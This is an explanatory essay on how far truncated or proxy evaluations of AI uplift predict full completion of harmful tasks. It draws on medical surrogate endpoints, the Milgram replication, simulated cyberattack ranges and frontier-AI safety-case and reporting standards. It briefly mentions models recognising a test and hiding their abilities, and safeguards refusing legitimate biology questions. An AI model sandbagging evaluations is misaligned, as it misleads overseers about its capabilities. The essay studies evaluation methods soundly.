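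Germany's equivalent body, IQWiG, counts a surrogate as highly reliable only if the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85. Regulators are often less strict. In a review of cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved based on surrogates, 61% of the approvals had no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival.

Trials that measure surrogates also tend to find larger effects. In one comparison of 185 trials, their effects were on average 28% to 48% larger than those in trials that measured final outcomes. These were different trials, so some of the gap may come from differences in the treatments. Still, an evaluator who assumes that an early gain will carry over in full is probably overestimating how much the AI system helps with the whole task.

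A less demanding approach than Prentice's is to ask how large an effect on the surrogate must be before we can expect any effect on the outcome. Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. Suppose complete trials of harmless tasks had shown that, among people who reach the stopping point, those with AI go on to finish at least half as often as those without it. An early ratio above 2 would then imply some uplift at the end, but the council's ratio of 1.7 would not be enough.

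Weir and Taylor describe three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The weakest is a plausible biological explanation, the next is a correlation among patients, and the strongest is a set of randomised trials in which treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome. Most truncated evaluations of AI depend on the weakest level, since they rely on the plausible assumption that someone with a better plan is more likely to succeed. Similarly plausible assumptions have been wrong in medicine, where drugs that steadied patients' heartbeats were expected to save lives and did not.

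### An obedience experiment that stopped at 150 volts

Psychologists have used a truncated design with an explicit link to the full task. In the 1960s Stanley Milgram told participants to give another person electric shocks, rising from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor, but participants didn't know that, and many became very distressed. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve the full experiment today. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) therefore stopped at 150 volts, where the actor first demands to be let out.

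Burger stopped at 150 volts because most of Milgram's participants who went past that point continued to the end. In the version Burger copied, 33 of 40 people went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) continued to 450. In Burger's study, 28 of 40 (70%) were ready to go on when he stopped them. If 79% of them had continued to 450 volts, the final rate would have been about 55%, compared with 65% in Milgram's experiment.

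That estimate is imprecise because the 79% comes from only 33 people. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 89%, which would put the final rate between 43% and 62% even if the 70% were exact.

Critics also doubted that the two experiments were similar enough to compare. Burger screened out people who might find the procedure too stressful, and told participants three times that they could leave and keep their payment. Alan Elms, who had worked with Milgram, argued in *Obedience Lite* (2009) that stopping at 150 volts removed much of the stress and conflict that made Milgram's experiment important. Someone willing to read out one more question at 150 volts hasn't yet had to ignore screaming, and Burger's participants may have been more or less willing to ignore it than Milgram's.

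Burger's second condition shows how a change in the situation can make early progress a poor guide to the final result. An actor posing as another participant refused to continue at 90 volts. This made little difference to the early measure, since 19 of the 30 real participants (63%) were still ready to go past 150 volts. But the 79% came from an experiment in which nobody else refused, so we can't use it to estimate how many of the 19 would have gone to the end. In one of Milgram's variations, two actors refused, one at 150 volts and the other at 210, and only four of 40 participants reached 450. The set-ups differed, but a refusal that has little effect on how many people pass 150 volts could greatly reduce how many reach the end.

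An evaluator who wants to stop early needs a completion rate from people or agents who had the chance to finish, in a setting close to the one being tested. The completion rates that phishing researchers borrowed from marketing meet only half of this requirement, because the customers did pay but were not fraud victims. The kind of help must also be similar. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a measure can be a valid surrogate for one treatment and fail for others. NICE wants thorough justification for applying a surrogate to a treatment that works differently. A chatbot that corrects mistakes as they happen works differently from a search engine, so completion rates from search engine users may not apply to it.

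### What happens in a simulated network

Simulated computer networks are one of the few places where evaluators can record both partial and full completion of an attack. UK AISI's 32-step network is the best-known example. According to The Decoder, it has about 20 machines, and the agent has to reach a protected database, starting without any passwords.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview an average of 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. A later version finished in six of ten, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). That post also reports that GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten attempts. The institute's first report put that number at two,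 according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the post doesn't explain the difference.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | On a chart only | 2, later given as 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | On a chart only | 6 |

The model with the higher average also finished more often, but only two models have both figures, which is far too few to show how closely the two measures are related. The completion counts are also small. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap as large as three completions to none about 21% of the time. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance would produce their gap of three to six about 37% of the time.

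The average for the first version of Mythos Preview also includes its three complete runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6. Most of the six-step gap between the models therefore comes from the complete runs, so the higher average was partly a result of finishing and not an independent early sign of it.

A step average is hard to convert into a completion rate. If a model had the same chance of passing every step and each run ended at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply that about 22% of runs finish, and an average of 22 steps would imply about 46%. The actual completion rates were 0% and 30%. With ten runs each, chance could explain both shortfalls, but so could a few steps that were much harder than the rest. In that case, many runs would stop at the same steps, and a model could improve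 its average for a long time without getting past the hardest one.

Before Mythos Preview, evaluators using this network had a growing record of partial progress but no completed runs. They could tell from it that models were improving, but not how many steps a model would average when it first finished a run.

The link between early progress and final success in this simulation might not hold in a real company, even if it is measured well. UK AISI says agents face no penalty for setting off alarms in its networks. In a real network, an agent could do equally well on the first ten steps, then lose its access because someone noticed it.

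### Do systems that start well also finish well?

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on two stages of an attack. The early stage was finding and exploiting flaws in 15 web applications, and the later stage was spreading through eight simulated company networks. The table gives the share of targets each system achieved, averaged over three attempts.

| Model | Web applications | Company networks |
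|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The systems rank in the same order in both stages, apart from a tie in the early one. On this evidence, a web test would have been a good way to guess which systems would do best inside a network, but not how far ahead they would be. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by only 1.5 percentage points in the early stage, but in the later stage it achieved more than twice as much as Opus 4.7.

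The match between the two stages also depends on averaging over repeated runs. In the results for a single attempt, Opus 4.7 came second on the web applications and tied for fourth in the networks, while Qwen 3.7 Max came fourth on the web applications and second in the networks. The researchers found large differences between repeated runs of the same system. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried a standard tool and failed to break into a server, and in another it wrote its own tool and got in. An evaluator who ran each system once could easily have concluded that the two stages were barely related.

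The figures for Opus 4.7 also exclude 12 trials in which it refused to continue. Systems good at one stage tend to be good at the other, but the two stages were separate tests with their own starting points, so the results don't show what share of successful break-ins would lead to control of a whole network.

In some of the later-stage failures, agents passed a step without getting what they needed for the next one. In one network, agents broke into the company's internal wiki, which contained the passwords needed to go further, but they didn't search it systematically and never found the route to the remaining machines. An experienced attacker with the same access would have been much closer to finishing, but would have received the same credit under a milestone for the break-in.

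### Failing before the step under test

A low completion rate can also mislead evaluators about which ability an agent lacks. The main test in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) was meant to show whether agents can remember something and use it later. An agent had to find a value on a small simulated network, carry out 2 to 20 other actions, then use the value to reach the final result.

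Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, succeeded in only five of 15 runs, but poor memory could explain at most one of its ten failures. Checkpoints showed that it found the value it had to remember in only six runs, and it succeeded in five of those.

The researchers suspected that the model was wasting time trying to log in to the wrong service. To test this, they ran the model twice on each of 92 new versions of the network, once with a hint about which services were websites and once with an uninformative message of the same length. They excluded five pairs of runs that had technical faults. In the remaining pairs, the hint raised the share of runs that found the value from 65.5% to 95.4%, and the share that finished from 64.4% to 94.3%. Across all valid runs, 97.6% of those that found the value went on to finish.

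For this model, finding the value was an excellent surrogate for finishing. An evaluator who stopped there and counted the successes would have predicted the final result almost exactly.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the study with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and early progress no longer predicted success at the end. The table compares the runs with the uninformative message.

| Model | Found the value | Finished |
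|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.9% | 44.0% |

The newer model did much better than the older one at the checkpoint but worse at the end. An evaluator using the older model's completion rate would have predicted that about 97% of the newer model's runs would finish, more than twice the actual share. The hint also reduced the share of the newer model's runs that found the value, from 98.9% to 79.1%.

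The study doesn't establish why the newer model failed later. Its fixed limits, such as the 1,024-token maximum for each response, may have suited one model better. The researchers also planned the comparison between the models to be only descriptive. But both models were tested on the same networks, with the same instructions and limits, so the result is a strong reason not to reuse one model's completion rate for the next.

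Here the surrogate made the newer model look more capable than it was, but it could just as easily have made it look less capable. If an older model often reaches a checkpoint and then fails, evaluators may start to treat the checkpoint as harmless. A newer model that reaches it equally often might usually go on to finish the task.

Systems also failed before reaching the step under test in the more realistic simulations. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete UK AISI's second network, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so UK AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. The later version completed the network in three of ten attempts. In the tests by Liu, Dai and colleagues, GPT-5.5 detected 35% of flaws two interactions away from an application's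 starting page, but 11% of those six away. Telling systems which pages had flaws raised their success rates by up to 22 percentage points.

An evaluator who sees a failure at the end should report how many runs reached the step of interest. If none did, the test provides no direct evidence about that step. To get such evidence, the evaluator would have to start some runs from a prepared state.

### Can measured similarity validate a proxy?

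Nobody can collect complete runs of a truly dangerous task, so any measured link between early progress and final success has to come from other tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a method for deciding which tasks are similar enough to the dangerous one to use. Researchers would describe each task with 18 numbers, covering the thinking, subject knowledge and resources it requires and the risks it poses. A formula would turn the numbers for two tasks into a similarity score.

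The researchers would then measure AI uplift on many pairs of tasks and check how well the uplift on one task in a pair predicts the uplift on the other. They would test the predictions out of sample, meaning on tasks they hadn't used to fit the predictions. If the predictions were accurate for pairs above a certain level of similarity, evaluators would have some reason to trust a proxy at least that similar to the dangerous task.

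Testing whether a proxy predicts final success would be better than choosing one because it seems sensible. Evaluators could find that a popular proxy predicts nothing, and they could do most of this testing with harmless tasks.

The proposed pass mark is low, though, and differs between the main text and the appendix. The main text suggests an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, where R² is the share of the variation in results that the predictions account for. The appendix requires only a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. Compared with always guessing the average, a proxy that just met the main text's standard would make typical prediction errors about 13% smaller, and one that just met the appendix's standard would make them about 3% smaller. IQWiG's correlation of 0.85 would make them almost 50% smaller.

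The paper's worked example uses invented numbers. Its proxy is designing a laboratory protocol for a harmless protein, and its target is writing a plan to acquire materials that could have harmful uses. The tasks get a similarity of 0.78, which the example converts into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. But the same assumed conversion would give even a proxy with zero similarity to its target a 68% chance of being valid. The similarity formula, as printed, is also flawed because doubling the importance of all 18 characteristics halves the score, although their relative importance hasn't changed.

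Vaccaro and colleagues offer these details as an illustration and say that researchers still have to choose and test the real ones. They could easily fix the formula, but it would be harder to fix the problem that both tasks in the example end in a written document. Even a perfect correlation between the tasks would show only that people who benefit from AI help with one kind of writing also benefit with another, but the evaluator wants to know what happens when someone acts on the plan.

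The similarity score may also miss the feature that matters most. Two laboratory tasks could be alike in difficulty, equipment and subject, but a chatbot might know much more about one than the other. An evaluator could add a nineteenth number for this, but only after realising that it matters. The researchers must still assume that the pattern extends to a dangerous task nobody has measured, however many harmless pairs they test.

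Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting each new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This would be much faster than running a trial for every model. But the forecasts depend on past relationships between test scores and uplift, and the two Gemini models show how quickly these can change. The spot checks would need to include some models with reassuring forecasts, since otherwise nobody would discover that the forecasts had become too low.

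### When someone else does the hard step

The link between early progress and final success can also change while the AI system stays the same. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes a beginner who uses AI to design an experiment and then has trained staff carry it out, or sends it to a "cloud laboratory", where automated equipment runs experiments for customers. It argues that this would largely remove the practical barriers in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and calls this route relatively unexplored.

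Suppose, for example, that 30% of beginners can write a workable plan without AI and 60% can with it. Suppose also that 5% of those with a workable plan succeed if they do the laboratory work themselves, and 80% succeed if they pay a laboratory to do it, unless the laboratory screens its orders and rejects nine in ten of the dangerous ones.

| Who does the laboratory work | Finishing without AI | Finishing with AI | Difference |
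|---|---|---|---|
| The beginner | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5 points |
| A paid laboratory without screening | 24% | 48% | 24 points |
| A paid laboratory that rejects nine in ten | 2.4% | 4.8% | 2.4 points |

AI doubles the completion rate in every row, and a test that stopped at the plan would give the same result for all three. But AI enables 16 times as many additional people to finish when an unscreened laboratory does the work as when beginners do it. An evaluator who measured the 5% in a careful trial and kept using it after such laboratories became available would greatly underestimate the risk.

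The commentary may be too quick to assume that the barriers would disappear. Much of the trouble in the trial by Hong and colleagues came from wrong information about DNA, and a machine that follows a wrong design perfectly will still fail. Trained staff might correct the design, but they might also ask what it is for. Someone who outsources the work no longer has to handle cells but has to get a stranger to accept the order, and a chatbot may be better or worse at helping with that than with the cells.

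Outsourcing could also reduce uplift. If a chatbot is mainly useful for working out why an experiment failed, a customer whose technician does this for him will gain little from it. In the table, AI helps only with the plan, so its advantage remains when someone else does the laboratory work. If a trial found that AI helped greatly with laboratory work, customers who outsource that work would not get the same benefit.

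The cybersecurity tests with hints give a rough idea of how an agent performs when part of the work is done for it. When Liu, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a map of each simulated company network and details of its weaknesses, the share of targets it achieved rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. It still missed more than half of the targets, so finding the weaknesses was evidently not the only bottleneck.

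Evaluators could measure such changes by running several versions of a harmless task, in which the participant either does every step, pays someone else to do the hardest one, or has a machine do it. They would need to follow each version to the end, because removing one bottleneck may expose another.

Suppose a local shop starts selling ready-made dispensers with timers. The council's bathtub test, in which volunteers build their own, would then measure a step that most pranksters can skip. *Declare and Justify* requires that success at a proxy be necessary for success at the real task, and building a dispenser no longer meets that standard. The council would learn more by letting its volunteers buy from the shop and finding out whether the shopkeeper asks why they need a timed dispenser for green dye.

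## What decisions can rest on partial results?

The town council has to decide now, without knowing how many fountains would turn green, whether to post a night guard, ask the chatbot's maker to block questions about timed dispensers, or do nothing. Suppose a guard costs $200 a night, cleaning the fountain costs $5,000, and no prank gets past a guard. Hiring a guard then saves money on average if the chance of a prank that night is above 4%. So the council only needs to know whether the chance is above 4%, not exactly what it is.

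People deciding whether to release an AI system, and with what safeguards, may find that a partial result is enough for one decision but useless for another, because the decisions depend on different claims.

| Claim | What partial evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model lacks an ability that an attacker would need | Repeated failure at a step nobody can avoid, after evaluators have tried hard to make the model succeed |
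| The model may be near a dangerous level | Good results on relevant steps, or a trend towards them |
| The model makes the harmful endpoint achievable | Results for the early steps, a control group, evidence about how many people would go on to finish, and a reason to think all this carries over to real use |

An excellent written plan suggests that a model may be near a dangerous level, but not that anyone could carry the plan out. A trial that finds no significant uplift also doesn't show that the model lacks a necessary ability. The trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success.

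### From a risk to a test result

In an *inability argument*, a developer claims that a model lacks an ability it would need to cause a harm, and so couldn't cause it even without safeguards. Developers can also argue that their safeguards would stop a capable model, or that a capable model would reliably behave well, but inability is the simplest argument to make. *Safety case template for frontier AI* shows how to build an inability argument about hacking in three steps.

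1. Turn the risk into specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, a technical person who isn't a hacker uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer looks for the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
2. Choose proxy tasks for each scenario. The template uses two sets of hacking puzzles, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The developer measures how people of different skill levels do without the model and bases the pass marks on their scores.
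3. Test the model on those tasks, both alone and with a person if the scenario calls for it. The argument holds if the model never raises the non-expert to the level of the next kind of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the puzzles alone and 25% with the model, while apprentices solve 40%. The model more than doubles the non-experts' score, but in the template's terms it "cannot uplift" them, because 25% is still below 40%. Someone who reads only the conclusion could think the model made no difference.

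The argument requires that failure at the puzzles imply the scenario is of no concern, as acknowledged in the template. A correlation between the puzzles and the real ability is not enough. The requirement is not met if the attacker has another route. A non-expert who can't find a flaw in the software might ask the model for an email that persuades an employee to reveal a password. Deceptive emails are a separate method in the template, so a full safety case would need tests for them too.

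But developers can't list attacks that nobody has thought of, and governments keep some known methods secret. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release, and accepts that harm could come faster than a developer can respond. A model may also first become useful in scenarios that aren't the easiest for people. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss.

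The argument can also fail because of poor elicitation. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools or extra training. Better tools alone can raise a score many times over, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo. In the puzzle example, a much smaller improvement, from 25% to 45%, would take the non-experts past the apprentices. Under the template, evaluators should keep improving the setup until further work gains little, and they should set cautious pass marks. With a pass mark of 20%, the score of 25% would have forced the developer to abandon the argument before anyone found the better tools.

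Even careful elicitation may not match what an attacker can do. The template gives the example of a government that could train the model further on a private database of software flaws. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model narrowly failing every part of a task might learn what it lacks from material an attacker gives it during use.

Developers also have a commercial reason to choose tasks that their model does badly, so the template suggests that outsiders check the choice.

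The template treats each claim as either true or false and leaves probabilities to later work. Suppose an argument needs five claims and the developer is 90% confident in each. The chance that all five hold is 59% if the claims are independent, and it could be as low as 50% if they aren't. The model might still be safe if one of the claims is false, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

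### Acting before a model is dangerous

A developer can leave a margin by adding safeguards when a model gets close to making the harmful endpoint achievable, because waiting for proof that it does would probably mean adding them too late. According to Barnett and Thiergart, both Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's first safety policy explicitly included such a "safety buffer".

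Suppose a score of 60 on a set of tests marks the dangerous level, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the company tests every four months. Scores can rise by 20 points between tests, so the company should act at 40. If progress speeds up to 8 points a month, the company will take no action on a model that scores 39, and that model's successor will score 71 by the next test. Scores now rise by 32 points between tests, so the company would have needed to act at 28.

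Testing more often helps with that problem, but Barnett and Thiergart also describe a case in which no margin would help. Evaluators look for precursors, which are abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If a single improvement in training produces both at once, evaluators get no warning. A margin is therefore not a guarantee, but it is still worth having because it helps if progress is gradual.

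Google has since made its margins more formal. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has added tracked tiers below its thresholds for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the weapons threshold and the tracked tier. With two levels, evaluators can report that a model is approaching a threshold without claiming that it is dangerous.

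OpenAI faced a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level, but it switched on the matching safeguards as a precaution. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), several companies strengthened safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices.

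Under this approach, a company needs evidence to leave the safeguards off, not to switch them on. Partial results suit this well, because good scores on the early steps are enough to show that the company can't rule out the danger. The safeguards mainly burden biologists whose legitimate questions the model refuses. People can also later cite a precautionary label, mistakenly, as proof that the system was dangerous.

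Precaution gets harder to apply once every new model triggers it. The company then has to consider the next threshold, where the safeguards cost more and the mere possibility that a model has reached it may not seem enough to justify them.

In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic assessed help with novel chemical and biological weapons partly by comparing the model with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model it had already judged to be below the threshold. This inability argument is reasonable if the models' shared weaknesses would stop an attacker and the earlier judgement was right, but outside reviewers had questioned how well supported that judgement was.

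Comparisons like this also get weaker as they accumulate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of a "ratcheting" effect, in which increasingly capable comparison models hide a worrying absolute level of capability. If each of ten successive models is 5% better than the one before, none looks like a large advance, but the last is 63% better than the model that the experts originally judged. An evaluator can avoid this by regularly repeating the full assessment.

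### Harder tests

In many tests of dangerous abilities, an evaluator learns more when a model fails than when it passes. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but a pass is only weak evidence that it is. In a sample report in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test is strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score is only minor evidence for that ability, so the model needs more testing.

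Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The table uses invented pass rates to show how that estimate changes after an easy test and after a hard one.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger if the model fails | Chance of danger if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 60% | 0.6% | 29% |
| Hard | 70% | 5% | 7% | 78% |

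A model that fails the easy test almost certainly cannot complete the full task, but passing raises the estimated chance that it can from 20% to only 29%. That increase may justify a minor precaution, but few companies would delay a product because of it.

People who want harder tests worry that, as models improve, a dangerous one might arrive before anyone has a test that could convince a sceptic. Developers replace each test that a model passes with a slightly harder one, and critics can always answer that the new test is still much easier than a real attack. The remedy is to agree now on a result that would justify very costly measures, and then build the test that could produce it. For example, beginners might get a budget, an empty room and several months to choose a method, buy the equipment and make a harmless virus.

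This is a strong argument for having some hard tests, but they can't replace the easy ones. In the table, a model that fails the hard test still has a 7% chance of being dangerous, about twelve times the chance for a model that fails the easy one. A developer who ran only hard tests might wrongly conclude that a model that failed them was safe.

People would also find it difficult to agree on what success rate should trigger action. Some would want drastic action if 5% of the beginners succeeded, and others would wait for 50%. If the control group did just as well, the result would be alarming, but restricting the AI system would do little to reduce the danger.

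### The whole chain

Some critics go further and say that only an analysis of the whole chain measures risk. Partial results can give the wrong direction for an effect as well as the wrong size. In the DNA task in Hong and colleagues' trial, the group with AI was ahead at the milestone but had fallen behind by the end. A doubling at the planning stage can also matter very little or a great deal, depending on whether a laboratory will do the rest of the work for anyone who pays. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* were highly doubtful that tasks done only on paper or a computer represent realistic routes to a weapon.

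Nobody can run the whole chain to its harmful end, so the critics must be asking for an estimate of the missing parts. A rough estimate can be enough for a decision. Suppose 100 people a year set out to turn the fountain green, and the council estimates that the chatbot raises the share who succeed by 0 to 12 percentage points. The fountain would then turn green 0 to 12 more times a year, and the extra cleaning would cost $0 to $60,000.

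If blocking the chatbot's advice costs $70,000 a year, blocking isn't worthwhile anywhere in that range. If it costs $1,000 a year, blocking is worthwhile as long as the chatbot causes at least one extra prank every five years. The council could reasonably decide in both cases without knowing the conditional completion rate, but at $30,000 a year it would need better evidence.

The method works less well for biological weapons. Nobody knows how many people would try, and the possible harm is so large that the range may run from negligible to catastrophic. *Safety case template for frontier AI* avoids numerical risk thresholds because linking test results to one would suggest a rigour that evaluators don't yet have. This is a good reason not to publish a single number. But a decision-maker who refuses to estimate the missing steps is still making an assumption about them, and publishing a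 range at least lets other people see that assumption.

Testing more of the chain isn't always better. Interviewees for *STREAM (ChemBio)* described a trade-off between following a whole route and studying a few steps closely. Giving participants few instructions can test whether they work out a method themselves, while giving them all a clear protocol can reveal more about their practical skills. Evaluators who let participants choose their own methods may also have to equip a laboratory for all of those methods.

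### A hierarchy of evidence

A third position accepts that cheap tests are imperfect and defends them anyway. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence about AI and biological weapons, from weakest to strongest:

- theoretical arguments, which drew attention and funding to the problem but don't convince sceptics
- tests run entirely on a computer, from multiple-choice exams to long tasks for AI agents
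- uplift trials in real laboratories
- actual attacks or near misses

SecureBio, which builds tests of this kind, compares them to the laboratory experiments that come before clinical trials of a drug. Developing such a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large uplift trial costs millions. Running an existing test on a new model costs much less than developing one. A developer can therefore use the same tests on every model and compare the results, which is impossible with a trial that happens once a year.

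SecureBio also lists many things that can go wrong. Test answers may leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. The score will be too low if elicitation is poor or if the model recognises the test and hides what it can do. Once a score affects regulation, a company could suppress it while the underlying ability keeps growing. Usefulness can also jump suddenly. Coding agents spread very quickly once they were good enough, and SecureBio thinks it may be impossible to say in advance what score would mark such a point in biology.

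These objections are serious, but most are reasons to improve the tests. The hardest to answer is that evaluators don't know how scores relate to harm, and they can't find out by running more tests. SecureBio proposes using a few good trials to calibrate the cheap tests. Researchers would record how participants used the AI system, find the mistakes it helped them avoid or led them into, and write test questions about the same mistakes. If the questions predicted which models helped people in the laboratory, evaluators could run them on every later model. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", after the blood tests that researchers use to estimate whether a vaccine will protect someone.

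These correlates are surrogate endpoints, so they need the same validation as any other proxy. A trial of three or four models provides only a small sample for learning how scores relate to uplift, and the relationship may not hold for the next model. SecureBio's plan still seems the best of the three for routine use because a developer can follow it for every release, but it depends on someone continuing to pay for trials.

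The ranking also assumes that people do each kind of study well. SecureBio says recruiting ten friends and renting a laboratory for a weekend is hardly better than an anecdote. A badly designed trial may find no effect only because it couldn't have detected one, and people may then read the result as "no risk". SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who were almost capable already, so even after a real attack, investigators might struggle to show that AI made the difference.

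### Results about last year's models

The main weakness of trials as a guide to decisions is that they are slow. The trial by Hong and colleagues took more than a year. If a company releases a model every four months and a trial takes a year from design to publication, the tested model will be three releases old when the results are published.

A trial that found a model didn't help beginners finish the task needs repeating sooner than one that found it did, because newer models might help even if the old one didn't. If the old model did help, its successors probably can too, and the developer can concentrate on whether its safeguards work.

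A company can release a model based on cheap tests and tighten its safeguards if a later trial goes badly, but only if it still controls the model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* points out that nobody can effectively take an open-source model offline, because other people have copies. The developer of an open-source model therefore needs stronger evidence before release and must look further ahead at how the model might improve. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks all developers to forecast how much prompts and tools will improve a model over the next three to six months, and asks for a further forecast of 12 to 24 months if the model will be open.

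Results can also arrive too late to affect a release, even if the tests are quick. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says that developers have sometimes left only hours or days between the results and the release, and asks them to state how much time their safety staff had to consider the evidence.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge a partial result only if they know how the evaluators got it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests, each scored one, half or zero. They cover how the test relates to a real threat, how graders marked it, how evaluators elicited the model's abilities, how the model and people scored, and how the company reached its conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body and print that body's statement. The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a clear report on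 a poor test can get full marks.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to three model reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. None of the three gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a specific result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

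The test format and the choice of comparison can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's designers asked for every correct answer instead, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that apparently didn't show up in the easier format. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

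The main criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* apply to tests without human participants, and an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift trials. The appendix asks evaluators to explain how they chose the task, whom they recruited, what training and which models participants had, and how they kept AI away from the control group. The standard asks for major limitations but doesn't list the stopping point or the omitted steps as separate items. A report on a truncated evaluation should list each of them separately. The table shows what the town council might write about its original test.

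| Item | The council's entry |
|---|---|
| Stopping point | A complete order at the mock shop, the second of five stages |
| Omitted steps | Building the dispenser, testing it and using it in the fountain |
| Harmless substitute | A mock shop that ships nothing and never questions an order |
| Control group | Twenty people with internet search and no chatbot |
| Elicitation | The public version of the chatbot, with its safeguards on and no training for the volunteers |
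| Claim | The chatbot increases the number of green fountains |
| Assumption linking the result to the claim | People who order with the chatbot's help finish more than 60% as often as people who order without it |

The 60% in the last entry comes from the council's results. The control group completed nine orders, which is 60% of the fifteen the chatbot group completed. Because the assumption is written down, a retired prankster can object if they think it is wrong, and the council knows what to measure next.

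*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks companies to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they told anyone credible this before the test. The council could tell the local newspaper in advance that it will ask for a block if the chatbot group completes at least five more orders than the control group. The council might still have a good reason to change that number later, as Anthropic did with its threshold for fatal errors in virology protocols. Because Anthropic published both figures, outsiders could check what difference the change made.
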